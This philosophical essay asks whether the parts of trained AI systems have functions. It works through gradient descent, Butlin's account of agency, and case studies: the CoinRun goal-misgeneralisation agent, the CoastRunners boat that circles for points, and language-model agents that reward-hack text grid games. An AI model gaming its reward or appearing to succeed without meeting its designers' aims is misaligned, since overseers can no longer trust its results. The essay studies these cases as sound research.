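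Suppose a line of code saves a multiplication, so programs that contain it score better and become the parents of more programs. Later programs contain the line partly because of what it did in earlier ones. This satisfies the first branch of Millikan's definition, so the line has the function of saving a multiplication. A useless line copied along with it gains no function, because it was not copied for anything it did. The programs also compete for places in the database, which satisfies Garson's condition that members of a population must affect one another's chances of persisting. Neither theory requires variation to be random, so the line can have a function even though language models propose changes that look promising.

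Gradient descent is harder to classify because it repeatedly alters one set of weights and makes no rival copies.

### Two weights

A network with only two weights is small enough to follow by hand. Its output is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and its target is x₁, so it should learn to pass on the first input and ignore the second. Each input is 1 or −1, and both weights start at zero. Let the error be the output minus the target. Gradient descent on half the squared error then changes each weight by

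−0.1 × error × that weight's input,

where 0.1 is a step size chosen for the example.

On the first step, the output is 0, so the error is −x₁. The first weight changes by 0.1 × x₁², which is always 0.1. The second changes by 0.1 × x₁x₂, which is 0.1 when the inputs agree and −0.1 when they differ. If the inputs are independent, the changes to the second weight average to zero over all the inputs, and each further step closes a tenth of the remaining gap between the first weight and 1.

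If the inputs always agree, the second input predicts the target as well as the first. Both weights rise together until they add up to 1, so each reaches 0.5.

| Steps | Independent inputs: w₁ and w₂ | Inputs that always agree: w₁ and w₂ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 |
| 1 | 0.10 and 0 | 0.10 and 0.10 |
| 10 | 0.65 and 0 | 0.45 and 0.45 |
| 50 | 0.99 and 0 | 0.50 and 0.50 |

The second network no longer makes errors in training, but it would fail if the inputs later differed. With inputs of 1 and −1, its output would be 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 instead of 1. This resembles the toad's mistake with the pellet. Both weights still do what they did in training, but that worked only because the inputs agreed.

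Any other pair of weights that added up to 1 would have done equally well in training. If the first weight had started at 0.6 and the second at 0, they would have ended at 0.8 and 0.2. *Learning the identity* (2026) makes a similar point about deep networks, whose layers can divide the same overall calculation in many ways. The division they end up with depends on the starting weights and the training.

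### Selection without losers

An evolutionary search could also solve the problem with independent inputs. Suppose that in each round it makes four copies of the network, each with 0.1 added to or subtracted from one weight, and keeps the copy with the smallest average squared error. The original network has an error of 1. Raising the first weight gives an error of 0.81, lowering it gives 1.21, and changing the second weight in either direction gives 1.01. The search therefore keeps the copy with the higher first weight, and after ten rounds the weights are 1 and 0.

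This search selects for a higher first weight. Gradient descent makes the same first change without producing the three losers, because it calculates which direction of change reduces the error. It has no reproduction in the usual sense and no population of rival networks. It also raises the first weight before that weight has done anything, based on what a higher weight would do, which is more like design than natural selection.

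These differences may not matter. Once the first weight has risen, its actual effects help to keep it there, because training would lower it again if it made the error larger on later examples. On Buller's weak theory, a trait has a function even if it never had a rival, provided it is hereditary and contributed to the fitness of earlier organisms. In training, each step passes the weights on to the next with small changes, much as heredity does, and reducing the error takes the place of contributing to fitness. If Buller is right, the absence of losing networks is a weak reason to deny that weights have functions.

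*Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity* (2025) instead places the population inside a single network. It treats the random starting weights as the variation, and gradient descent as the process that amplifies useful patterns and weakens the rest. This may describe part of what happens in large networks. But the two weights in the example both start at zero, so they reach 1 and 0 without any initial variation to select from.

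If the weights are treated as rivals, Garson's theory also has the strange result that the first weight would have a function when it does half the job but not when it does the whole job. When the inputs always agree, the weights share the job and affect each other, because any error that one removes is no longer there for the other to reduce. When the inputs are independent, the first weight does the whole job, and neither weight affects the other on average, just as one rock on a beach doesn't affect how fast another erodes.

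Reinforcement learning fits Garson's theory better. If a model produces eight responses to a problem and two are correct, the competing responses actually exist. Making some responses more probable makes others less probable, because the probabilities add up to 1. This is much like the infant that tries different cries and keeps the one that brings its father. On the generalized theory, a tendency to check a calculation before answering could acquire a function in this way, even if the weights behind it had no functions from pre-training.

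### Functions from learning

Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, does not try to show that training is literally a kind of natural selection. He argues that both belong to a wider class of processes in which things persist because of their effects. Each such process involves:

- an entity, such as a population or a network, with features that can persist or change;
- an environment;
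- inputs from the environment to the entity;
- outputs that affect the environment; and
- feedback that determines which features persist.

In learning, the features are combinations of weights or habits of behaviour within one system. Butlin holds that in both selection and learning, a feature that has become stable has the function of producing the effect that made it stable.

This raises the problem of the leaking hose again, since the leak also persists because of its effects. Butlin follows Nicholas Shea's 2018 book *Representation in Cognitive Science*, which lists the processes that can give rise to functions instead of looking for one general rule to exclude the leak. These processes include natural selection and learning from feedback, and neither produced the leak.

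A list like this could be chosen just to include the wanted cases and leave out the others. Shea includes learning because, like natural selection, it builds complex systems that can reliably bring about certain outcomes in varied conditions. Landau and Keren (2026) conclude in *The Concept of Representation in ML* that Shea's theory doesn't require a system to have evolved, so it can apply to language models. Butlin adds that every actual form of learning comes from natural selection or design.

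Goldstein and Levinstein defend a similar conclusion. They think the main difference between training and natural selection is that mutations are random, whereas gradient descent changes weights in the direction of lower loss. They consider this irrelevant because both processes establish a goal and a difference between normal and abnormal ways of pursuing it. They seem right that randomness is irrelevant, as AlphaEvolve also suggests, but their argument doesn't address the absence of rivals.

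A better argument is that learned functions meet the demands philosophers usually make of a theory of function. The first weight in the example is close to 1 because passing on the first input reduced the error, so its function helps explain why it has that value. If the weight later proved useful for recognising stolen copies of the network, that would be a lucky benefit. And if a memory fault in the computer reset the weight to zero, it could no longer do what training had preserved it for, so we could call this a malfunction. Anyone who denies that weights have functions because nothing reproduced would have to give up these distinctions or explain them another way.

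This argument is less convincing for individual weights in a large model. Some may make almost no difference to the loss, and others may have drifted to their values by chance. Training produced the whole model, but that does not show that every part has a function, just as selection on a genome does not show that every stretch of DNA has one.

### Text, raters and the world

Even if training gives a model's parts functions, those functions may concern only text. Pre-training rewards a true statement only when it is also the most likely continuation. This matters for the teleosemantic theories discussed in the case of the toad, which hold that what an internal state represents depends on its function.

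Coelho Mollo and Millière think that some of a model's internal states have the function of tracking the world. Their stronger argument concerns preference tuning. If judges always prefer the more factually accurate of two responses, internal states that carry information about the world help the model satisfy the judges, and training preserves those states for that reason. The states then have the function of tracking the world even if the model often gets things wrong.

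Coelho Mollo and Millière also argue, more tentatively, that pre-training can be enough in limited domains. There are far more ways to describe a situation than situations, so it can be more efficient for a network to track the situation than to memorise the descriptions. In Othello-GPT, states that tracked the board improved its predictions, so training preserved them. But Othello has fixed rules and a small board, and they accept that ordinary text is much messier.

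Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, accepts that a model's contact with the world can be indirect, since people also talk about many things they know only from other people's words. But he finds it odd that a marginal procedure such as fine-tuning, which isn't what makes language models impressive, could determine whether a model represents the world. Coelho Mollo and Millière answer that whether a system represents the world is separate from how impressive it is. Some simple animals have states that represent the world, and a complex system might produce impressive results without any such states. Fine-tuning is also no longer marginal, and in a 2026 post about their article they describe it as more and more central to what the models can do.

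Two papers from 2026 question what this training selects for. *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* (2026) argues that the features of a pre-trained model represent statistics about which words occur together, and that fine-tuning redirects them towards human beliefs. Sober's distinction supports the second point. Judges usually prefer true answers because they believe them, so they also reward mistakes they share. Fine-tuning therefore selects for agreement with the judges, and for truth only to the extent that truth explains their approval. The same difficulty arose over whether the toad's detector was for small, dark, moving things or for food.

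Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’?*, grants that training involves genuine selection but says that it selects for adequate language. A frog that snaps at shadows goes hungry, whereas a language model is only scored by someone who reads its output. The people who rate the answers have experienced fire and dogs, and the model is connected to the world only through them. Cojocariu imagines settlers on Mars whose own language soon adapts to life there, while the model they brought, which was trained on Earth, still recommends going outside for fresh air.

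Borrowing a standard from someone else cannot be the whole problem, because breeders selected pointers, a kind of hunting dog, by human standards, and a pointer's nose still tracks real birds. Unlike the pointer, the model has no present contact with the thing in question. The story about Mars is also less damaging than it looks, because any selected function depends on past conditions. A toad in a room full of lead pellets would keep snapping at them too. But Cojocariu is right that a fly activates the frog's detector while the fly is present, whereas a model that receives only text has no such link to a fire.

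The objection also applies less well to some newer systems. When a program checks a model's mathematical answer or runs its code, the score does not depend on a rater's beliefs, though what the program checks is still symbolic. Coelho Mollo and Millière point to robots whose models train on images, movements and language together. Some of these models' internal states persist because they help the robot choose actions that have the right results in the world, so their connection to the world does not depend entirely on what people have written.

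None of these objections shows that parts of language models have no functions. A state selected for predicting words has the function of helping to predict words, whether or not it also represents anything outside the text.

### Parts with functions and systems with goals

A heart has a function but no goals, and Butlin draws the same distinction in machine learning. One of the two programs he discusses is AlexNet, from 2012, which learned to sort images into 1,000 categories from correctly labelled examples. On his account, parts of AlexNet have functions, such as helping to identify pandas, but AlexNet has no goals. The label it gives one image has no effect on which image comes next, so it could not learn to do one thing for the sake of a later result.

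DQN, a program that learned to play Atari video games, could. It estimates the total future reward, Q(s, a), of taking action a in situation s. After each action it adjusts the estimate in the direction of

R + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a),

where R is the immediate reward, s′ is the new situation, a′ is the action that looks best there, and γ makes later rewards count for less. Suppose opening a door scores nothing but leads to a room where the best action is worth 10 points. If γ is 0.9 and the estimate for opening the door is 0, the formula gives 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 9, so that estimate rises. Credit for the points passes back to the action that made them possible.

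Butlin holds that a system has goals, and is an agent in a minimal sense, only if what it does was shaped by learning that is sensitive to how its outputs affect its later inputs and rewards. In 2022 he concluded that pre-trained language models are not agents, because the text they train on does not depend on their predictions. He added that a model could not learn to produce one output for the sake of later ones unless its training let outputs affect later inputs and included some way to evaluate whole sequences.

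Many current models have had such training. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls reinforcement learning the basis of modern reasoning models, which write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. Each token becomes part of the input for the next, and the reward depends on the final answer. A useful early step becomes more probable because it leads to a rewarded answer, and this seems to meet both of Butlin's requirements.

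Someone might object that the whole response is a single action. Training would then resemble a bandit problem, in which a program learns which of several slot machines pays best but never changes the situation it faces. Butlin denies that solving such problems makes a system an agent. Davis and Recht's result may seem to support treating the response as a single action, since it concerns only the probability that a complete response is correct.

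But Butlin counts systems as having goals if they learn by a simple method called Monte Carlo control, which records how much reward followed each action in each situation and favours the actions with the highest average. The system need not represent where its actions lead. Training that gives every token credit for the final answer works in a broadly similar way. The bandit comparison is weaker still for models that learn to use tools. A coding model may run a test, receive an error message that depends on what it wrote, and then edit the program. If its training rewards only the finished program, it learns to act for the sake of later results. So by Butlin's criteria, models trained in this way have goals, while his verdict on models with only pre-training still stands.

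Butlin argues that a system trained on examples of an agent's behaviour is not an agent, because its learning was not sensitive to later results. Companies often train small models to reproduce the written reasoning of larger ones. On his view, such a model might solve the same problems by the same steps as the larger model and yet have no goals. Butlin can accept this, as he accepts that Swampman would not at first be an agent. But the distinction is of little use to anyone who attributes goals to predict behaviour, if the two models behave alike.

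### What each theory implies

Coelho Mollo and Millière imagine a counterpart to the instant lion, Swamp LLM, an untrained model whose random starting weights happen to match a trained model's exactly. They hold that its internal states have no functions, although even brief fine-tuning would begin to give them some. On the causal-role theory, the parts of the two models have the same functions, because the same interventions would have the same results. On that theory, however, a part cannot malfunction. If an engineer compressed the trained model to save memory and its Texas features stopped responding to Dallas, they would only have lost that role.

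The answer depends on the version of the selected-effects theory. If functions require a lineage of copies, lines of code in AlphaEvolve's programs can have them, but gradient descent does not directly give functions to weights. Under the second branch of Millikan's theory, weights might get functions indirectly, from the training method that produced them, as Conley suggested for synapses. Engineers kept and copied those methods because they produced networks that predicted well. Garson's theory applies most easily to tendencies that won out over others in reinforcement learning. Butlin's and Shea's accounts, and Buller's weak theory if we extend it to training, also cover parts formed in pre-training. These broader accounts seem preferable because they let us explain why a weight has its value and say when it has stopped performing its function.

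The organisational theory gives the opposite result. A language model's weights stay unchanged in storage whether or not anyone runs the model, so its activity does not maintain them. Its parts therefore do not help to maintain the system that maintains them, and on this theory they have no functions.

Bigelow and Pargetter's propensity theory depends on survival, and a language model is not alive. We could extend the theory by counting a model as surviving while people keep copying and running it. Parts that make its answers accurate would then have functions, but so would parts that make its answers flattering, if flattery kept customers. Swamp LLM's parts would have the same functions, since people would find it just as useful.

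On the goal-contribution theory, parts of artefacts can have functions by regularly contributing to their users' goals. The Texas features therefore have the function of helping people get correct answers about Texas. If Butlin's criteria are right, some models also have goals of their own. But Dong and Piccinini's list of biological goals does not include earning a reward in training.

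## A game-playing agent: selected functions and designers' intentions

What the makers of a language model want from it is hard to state exactly, so it is hard to tell when training has produced something else. This is easier with simple video games, because the aim and the reward can each be stated in a sentence. In CoinRun, the player starts at the left of a level and has to run and jump to a coin while avoiding enemies and obstacles. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents to play it. Each agent was a neural network that received the screen image and chose moves. It earned 10 points for touching the coin, which ended the game, and nothing for anything else. Training ran for 200 million steps on 100,000 computer-generated levels, all with the coin at the far right, next to a wall.

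### The coin moves

The agent learned to reach the coin reliably. The researchers then put the coin in random places within the agent's reach, and the agent mostly ran past it to the end of the level. It still jumped over obstacles and dodged enemies, so it had kept its skill. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent remains capable in new circumstances but behaves as if it were pursuing something other than what its training rewarded.

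The raw score can hide the problem. When Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment in *CoinRun*, their agent got the coin in 59.13 percent of 50,000 levels, but a program that chose at random among three rightward moves got it in 55.5 percent just by bumping into it. In one level, the trained agent reached the right-hand wall and kept jumping against it, with the coin in plain view behind the agent.

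Langosco and colleagues also examined their agent's "actor", which chooses moves, and its "critic", which estimates how much reward is still to come. Training uses the critic's estimates to adjust the actor. These estimates were much higher near the end wall than elsewhere, with the highest just in front of it, and a visible coin made no discernible difference to them. Despite these estimates, "go right" describes the actor better than "go to the wall", because when the researchers made the wall permeable, the agent ran through it and onwards all 114 times that it got there.

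Placing the coin at random in only 2 percent of the training levels largely fixed the problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a replication in which spreading the coins over the rightmost fifth of each level was enough for the agent to find them anywhere.

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, measured how common such exceptions have to be to change what the agent learns. In one of their games, a mouse searches a maze for cheese, which is usually in the top left corner. With ordinary training, the mouse kept heading for the corner unless the cheese was elsewhere in at least about 10 percent of training levels. In a similar game, where the cheese usually sat on a dish, it was enough for the cheese to be off the dish in about 1 percent of levels.

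Adding a few levels where the cheese is away from the corner may not stop a mouse from learning to run to the corner. If finding the cheese earns 1 point and the cheese is elsewhere in 1 percent of levels, a mouse that always runs to the corner averages at least 0.99 points, so training can raise its average by at most 0.01. The researchers therefore concentrate training on levels with high "regret", meaning the gap between the best possible score and the agent's own. The corner-seeking mouse has zero regret when the cheese is in the corner and up to 1 when it is elsewhere, so training increasingly uses levels where it is elsewhere. In the corner game, every version of this method worked when the cheese was away from the corner in only 1 percent of the original levels.

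### What running right is for

Training made running right more probable because running right led to the coin, and only the coin earned points. If selected functions can come from learning, the function of running right is to get the coin, which is also the aim of the game. On this reading, an agent that runs past the coin has failed. It is in abnormal conditions, because its success in training depended on a coin at the end, and the coin is no longer there. Millikan treats the toad's snap at a pellet in the same way.

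Sober's distinction supports this reading against one rival. If the researchers had kept the wall and left out the coin, running to the wall would have earned no reward, and training would not have favoured it. So there was selection for reaching the coin, and reaching the wall was a free rider.

Neander's rule, that a detector's function depends on what it can respond to, gives a narrower reading. This agent hardly responds to coins, but training did favour its tendency to go right. Its function would then be to move right, and it performs that function perfectly when it runs past the coin. Its behaviour fits this description well, since it jumps and dodges in ways that keep it moving right, and nothing it does looks like a failed attempt to reach the coin.

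Each reading suits a different item. Running right consists in moving right, so saying that running right is for moving right is as odd as saying that the heartbeat is for beating. But the parts of the network that produce the running can have the function of moving the agent right, because training strengthened them for doing so. The two readings pick out steps in one chain, as Goode and Griffiths argued about the toad. The parts move the agent right, this brings it to the coin, and the coin earns points. After somebody moves the coin, the first step succeeds and the second usually fails. When the second step fails, no part of the network is broken, but the behaviour has not done what training favoured it for.

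The agent's function is also distinct from what Langosco and colleagues call its "behavioural objective", the reward it appears to pursue. They identify this objective from behaviour alone, by asking whether a path is more probable if it came from something pursuing a goal or something following a fixed rule. In a small grid world, their method gave a 0.9999 probability of being goal-directed to a path that led efficiently to the goal's former location, and 0.07 to a mostly random path. An agent whose weights arose by chance could pass the same test, though it would have no selected functions. The CoinRun agent can therefore have moving right as its behavioural objective even if its running has the function of getting coins.

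### A boat that never finishes

If the function of running right in CoinRun is to get coins, the selected function matches the designers' intention, and the agent merely fails to fulfil it. The two clearly diverge when the reward itself differs from the aim. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent that learned to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. People understand the aim as finishing the race quickly, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route. The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a wide circle and repeatedly knock over three targets just as they reappeared. It caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, yet it scored on average 20 percent more than human players.

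DeepMind (2020) describes the points for targets as a shaping reward, a reward for intermediate steps that is meant to make a task easier to learn. Here the extra points changed which behaviour was best. Training favoured circling because it hit targets and so earned points. On the selected-effects theory, hitting targets and earning points is therefore the function of circling, even though nobody wanted the boat to circle. Langosco and colleagues point out that the boat scores highly on the reward it was trained with, whereas their CoinRun agent scores poorly on its reward once the coin has moved.

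Language models can exploit rewards in similar ways. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) turned a set of small grid games into text. Each game has a visible reward and a hidden score for what the designer wants. In one, the agent is meant to water tomatoes, but it can stand on a square from which every tomato looks watered. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini averaged 13.26 on the visible reward but 3.41 on the hidden score. The researchers then trained smaller models on the visible rewards of several games, and the gap between the two scores widened.

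Only the trained models have a selected function that differs from the designer's aim. GPT-5-mini had no training on these games, and its instructions did not mention what the designer wanted. In another game, a simplified boat race, it stepped on and off a single square to collect points, much like the boat in the lagoon. But no training had favoured this behaviour for earning those points, and it earned less than half as much as another model did by completing laps. Because the two behaviours have different histories, the boat's circling has a function on the selected-effects theory, whereas the language model's stepping back and forth may have none.

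### Training that fits two aims

In CoinRun the reward was correct, but the training levels did not distinguish getting the coin from going to the end. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) defines this situation formally. A training environment is ambiguous between two objectives if exactly the same behaviors are best for both in every version of it used for training. An agent can then earn the maximum reward by learning to pursue either objective.

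Langosco and colleagues produced another ambiguity by rewarding an agent for reaching a yellow diagonal line in a maze. When they then gave it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem, it went to the gem 89 percent of the time. Nothing in training settled whether colour or shape mattered, though perhaps the agent should have preferred the line.

This kind of ambiguity about what an agent could learn from its rewards need not make the agent's function equally ambiguous. Going to the end and getting the coin were equally good strategies in training, but the points were for getting the coin. The training history is less helpful for the yellow line, because the rewarded object was both yellow and a line, and the program would have rewarded it under either description. The selected-effects theory may have to leave the function open in this case. The designer's intention could still be definite,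 for example if the designer had always wanted the agent to get yellow things.

### Preferences nobody trained

Some features of a trained agent are by-products that have a causal role but no selected function. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to reach coloured shapes in mazes. Twelve learned to pursue one object, such as a red cross, and the others learned to pursue two in sequence. The researchers then put each agent in mazes containing two objects and recorded which it reached first. They tested 276 pairs, some with a colour or shape that had never appeared in training.

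The agents chose fairly consistently between two objects, although nothing in training had required them to make such a choice. Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent, and with these scores they could predict which of two objects the agent would choose more often in 89.73 percent of the pairs they had held back. These agents generally followed shape more than colour, unlike the agent that chose the yellow gem. Training on one feature could also make an agent seek or avoid another feature that its goal did not have.

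An agent's preference for a colour it never saw in training helps to explain where it goes, so the preference has a causal role. But training cannot have selected for it, because no objects of that colour were present, so it is more like a spandrel. Other preferences resemble vestiges. After the second stage of training, agents still tended to value features of their first goal, even when those features no longer helped earn the reward.

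*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) describes a language model agent that always succeeded in a grid world where it needed a key to open a door. But objects that looked like goals and served no purpose in the task also influenced its behaviour. The researchers suggest that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games. If so, the association's function may be to help the model predict text about games, and its effect on the agent's route may be a by-product.

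### Functions from plans

All of this assumes that an agent gets its functions from training. But an agent is also an artefact, and many philosophers think that the functions of artefacts depend on what people intend them for or do with them. Intention alone is not enough. De Ridder (2006), in *The (Alleged) Inherent Normativity of Technological Explanations*, imagines a mad designer who tries to build a spacecraft from matchsticks. The result isn't a spacecraft, because matchsticks could never work as one.

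De Ridder favours a theory by Pieter Vermaas and Wybo Houkes, who begin with the idea of a use plan, a series of actions in which somebody uses an object to achieve a goal. On their theory, a person is justified in ascribing a function to an artefact, relative to a use plan, if:

1. the person believes that the artefact has a certain capacity, and that the plan succeeds partly because of it;
2. the person can justify these beliefs; and
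3. the people who developed the plan chose the artefact for that capacity and told others about the plan.

Since justified beliefs can be false, the theory allows for malfunction. If a practical joker has secretly removed the microphone from a phone, its owner is still justified in ascribing to it the function of making calls. Once the owner discovers the joke, they will no longer believe that the phone can make calls, so De Ridder amends the first condition to include capacities that the artefact should have had.

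Suppose a company trains the CoinRun agent to collect coins for players, tests it only with coins at the right-hand end of a level, and sells it with instructions. The company intends the agent to collect coins wherever they are, but its tests justify only the belief that the agent can collect them at the end of a level. So on Vermaas and Houkes's theory, it is doubtful that anyone may ascribe to the agent the function of collecting coins wherever they are, even if the company's intention is sincere.

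In the real experiment, Langosco and colleagues kept the coin in one place during training to demonstrate goal misgeneralisation. Their use plan was to train an agent, move the coin and show people what happened, and it succeeded because the agent could run capably past the coin. On this theory, demonstrating the failure is therefore a function of the agent. Collecting coins was the "intended objective" only in the sense that the researchers had rewarded the agent for it.

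In *Of marigold beer*, Preston (2003) applies Vermaas and Houkes's four requirements for a theory of artefact function to their own theory. The first requirement is to separate proper functions from accidental uses, and the fourth is to give proper functions to newly invented artefacts. Vermaas and Houkes had argued that theories based on how artefacts are reproduced fail the fourth. Preston replies that theories based on intentions, including theirs, fail the first, and that there may be no theory that meets all four. She would give up the fourth to preserve the social side of artefact functions.

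If an artefact's function depends on why people keep making things of its kind, the first CoinRun agent had no proper function when it was new. Later researchers trained similar agents because the first had run past the coin, so the later agents may have the proper function of demonstrating misgeneralisation. This account fits an established laboratory example better than the company's new product, because buyers could reasonably complain that the product does not do what it is for, even if it is the first of its kind.

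### Training or use

Cappelen and Dever (2021), in *Making AI Intelligible*, apply ideas about function to the question of what makes an AI system's output mean something. Their main example is SmartCredit, a network that gives a bank's customer a credit score of 550. It was trained to match the scores that human assessors had given in millions of old cases. They consider a teleofunctional account of how such a system's output can mean something about a person, and discuss which kind of teleology might apply to the system.

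A system's function could come from its training or from its use. If it comes from training, SmartCredit's function is to agree with past assessors, including in any prejudices they shared; if it comes from use, its function is to measure whether people are likely to repay. Similarly, the function of the company's agent is to get coins where they were placed in training if training determines it, or to get coins anywhere if the buyers' use does.

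Fourie (2025), in *An Aristotelian Ontology of Instrumental Goals*, combines the options. Following Aristotle, Fourie holds that an artefact has no purpose of its own, only ends that its makers impose and its users sustain. People can impose ends on an AI system through training, design or deployment. Different ends can apply at different levels of the system, where they may agree, overlap or conflict. On this view, we can describe both the points and the race as ends of the boat, because people imposed both. But we would still need to say which of them counts when judging whether the boat is working.

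*Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics*, a paper for a 2026 conference, bases function on use and introduces the term "deployment function". A whole AI system has the deployment function of doing something if people design, deploy or use it to do that. A component's function is whatever it does that contributes to the system's function. So a chatbot that people deploy to answer factual questions has the function of answering them, even if its training rewarded only predicting the next word.

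The second step answers Hurshman's 2024 argument that the parts of a neural network have no functions derived from intentions, because engineers do not design the parts one by one and often have no beliefs about what a part does. The reply appeals to ancient Roman concrete, which lasts unusually well in seawater because certain minerals in it form plates that resist fracture. The Romans knew nothing about these plates, but they wanted durable concrete, and the minerals had the function of forming plates because this made the concrete durable. The example isn't fully decisive, since the minerals may also have had a selected function if Roman builders kept using the recipe because the concrete lasted.

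On this theory, the company's agent has the function of collecting coins wherever they are, because that is what people bought it for. It fails when it runs past one. The parts that move it to the right help it collect coins, since many coins lie in its path, so moving it to the right is their deployment function, and they perform it. No part has the function of finding coins to the left, because no part contributes to collecting coins in that way. The product is therefore defective even though every part performs its function, which seems the right verdict on a badly designed machine.

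The theory has more trouble with a component that breaks. The 2026 proposal is meant to improve on Cummins's theory by counting a part as malfunctioning when it fails to make its "characteristic contribution" to the system's function. But under the proposal's definition, a part has a function only if it contributes by performing it, and a broken part contributes nothing. To identify its characteristic contribution, we have to appeal to what it used to do, what similar parts do or what training preserved it for. The users' intentions set a standard for the whole system but don't determine which part has failed to meet it.

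The proposal also argues that deployment functions are more relevant to interpretability research, because researchers want to know how a model's parts contribute to the tasks people use it for now. They often do, but they also want to predict failures, as the proposal acknowledges, and a model's past can matter more for this than its present use. For example, anyone who knew that the coin was always on the right in training had reason to expect trouble when it moved. Brown and Young found that they could predict their agents' choices better from the whole course of training than from its last stage alone, although ignoring the order of the stages made their predictions only slightly worse. Training history is therefore useful whether or not we describe it in terms of functions.

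### Functional and desirable

The boat shows most clearly which theories allow functions to diverge from intentions. On the selected-effects theory, circling has the function of earning points, regardless of what anyone intended. On the causal-role theory, it has the same function in an analysis of how the boat gets its score, and a different one in an analysis of how the boat catches fire. On theories that base functions on plans or use, the boat is a failed racer, and circling gains a function only when somebody finds a use for it. OpenAI used it to illustrate a badly chosen reward. Even on these theories, a system's function can differ from what its designers intended if its users adopt it for something else, and its parts can have functions that nobody foresaw. The goal-contribution theory gives a similar answer, since it ties the functions of artefacts to their users' goals.

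None of these theories implies that a functional behaviour is desirable. A selected function is a fact about what training favoured, and Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, stresses that we cannot work out what ought to happen just by studying what is the case. Basing functions on intentions does not make functional behaviour desirable either. Gabriel distinguishes an AI system that follows a person's instructions from one that does what the person intends, and both from one that does what is good for the person. King Midas, for example, got exactly what he asked for when everything he touched turned to gold, but it was not good for him.

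A system that does just what its designers want may still be harmful, because they may want something malicious, as Dung (2023) notes in *Current cases of AI misalignment and their implications for future risks*. Suppose a fraudster trains an agent by rewarding it for emptying bank accounts, then sells it to other fraudsters with instructions for use. When the agent empties an account, it does what its training favoured, what its designer intended and what its users bought it for.
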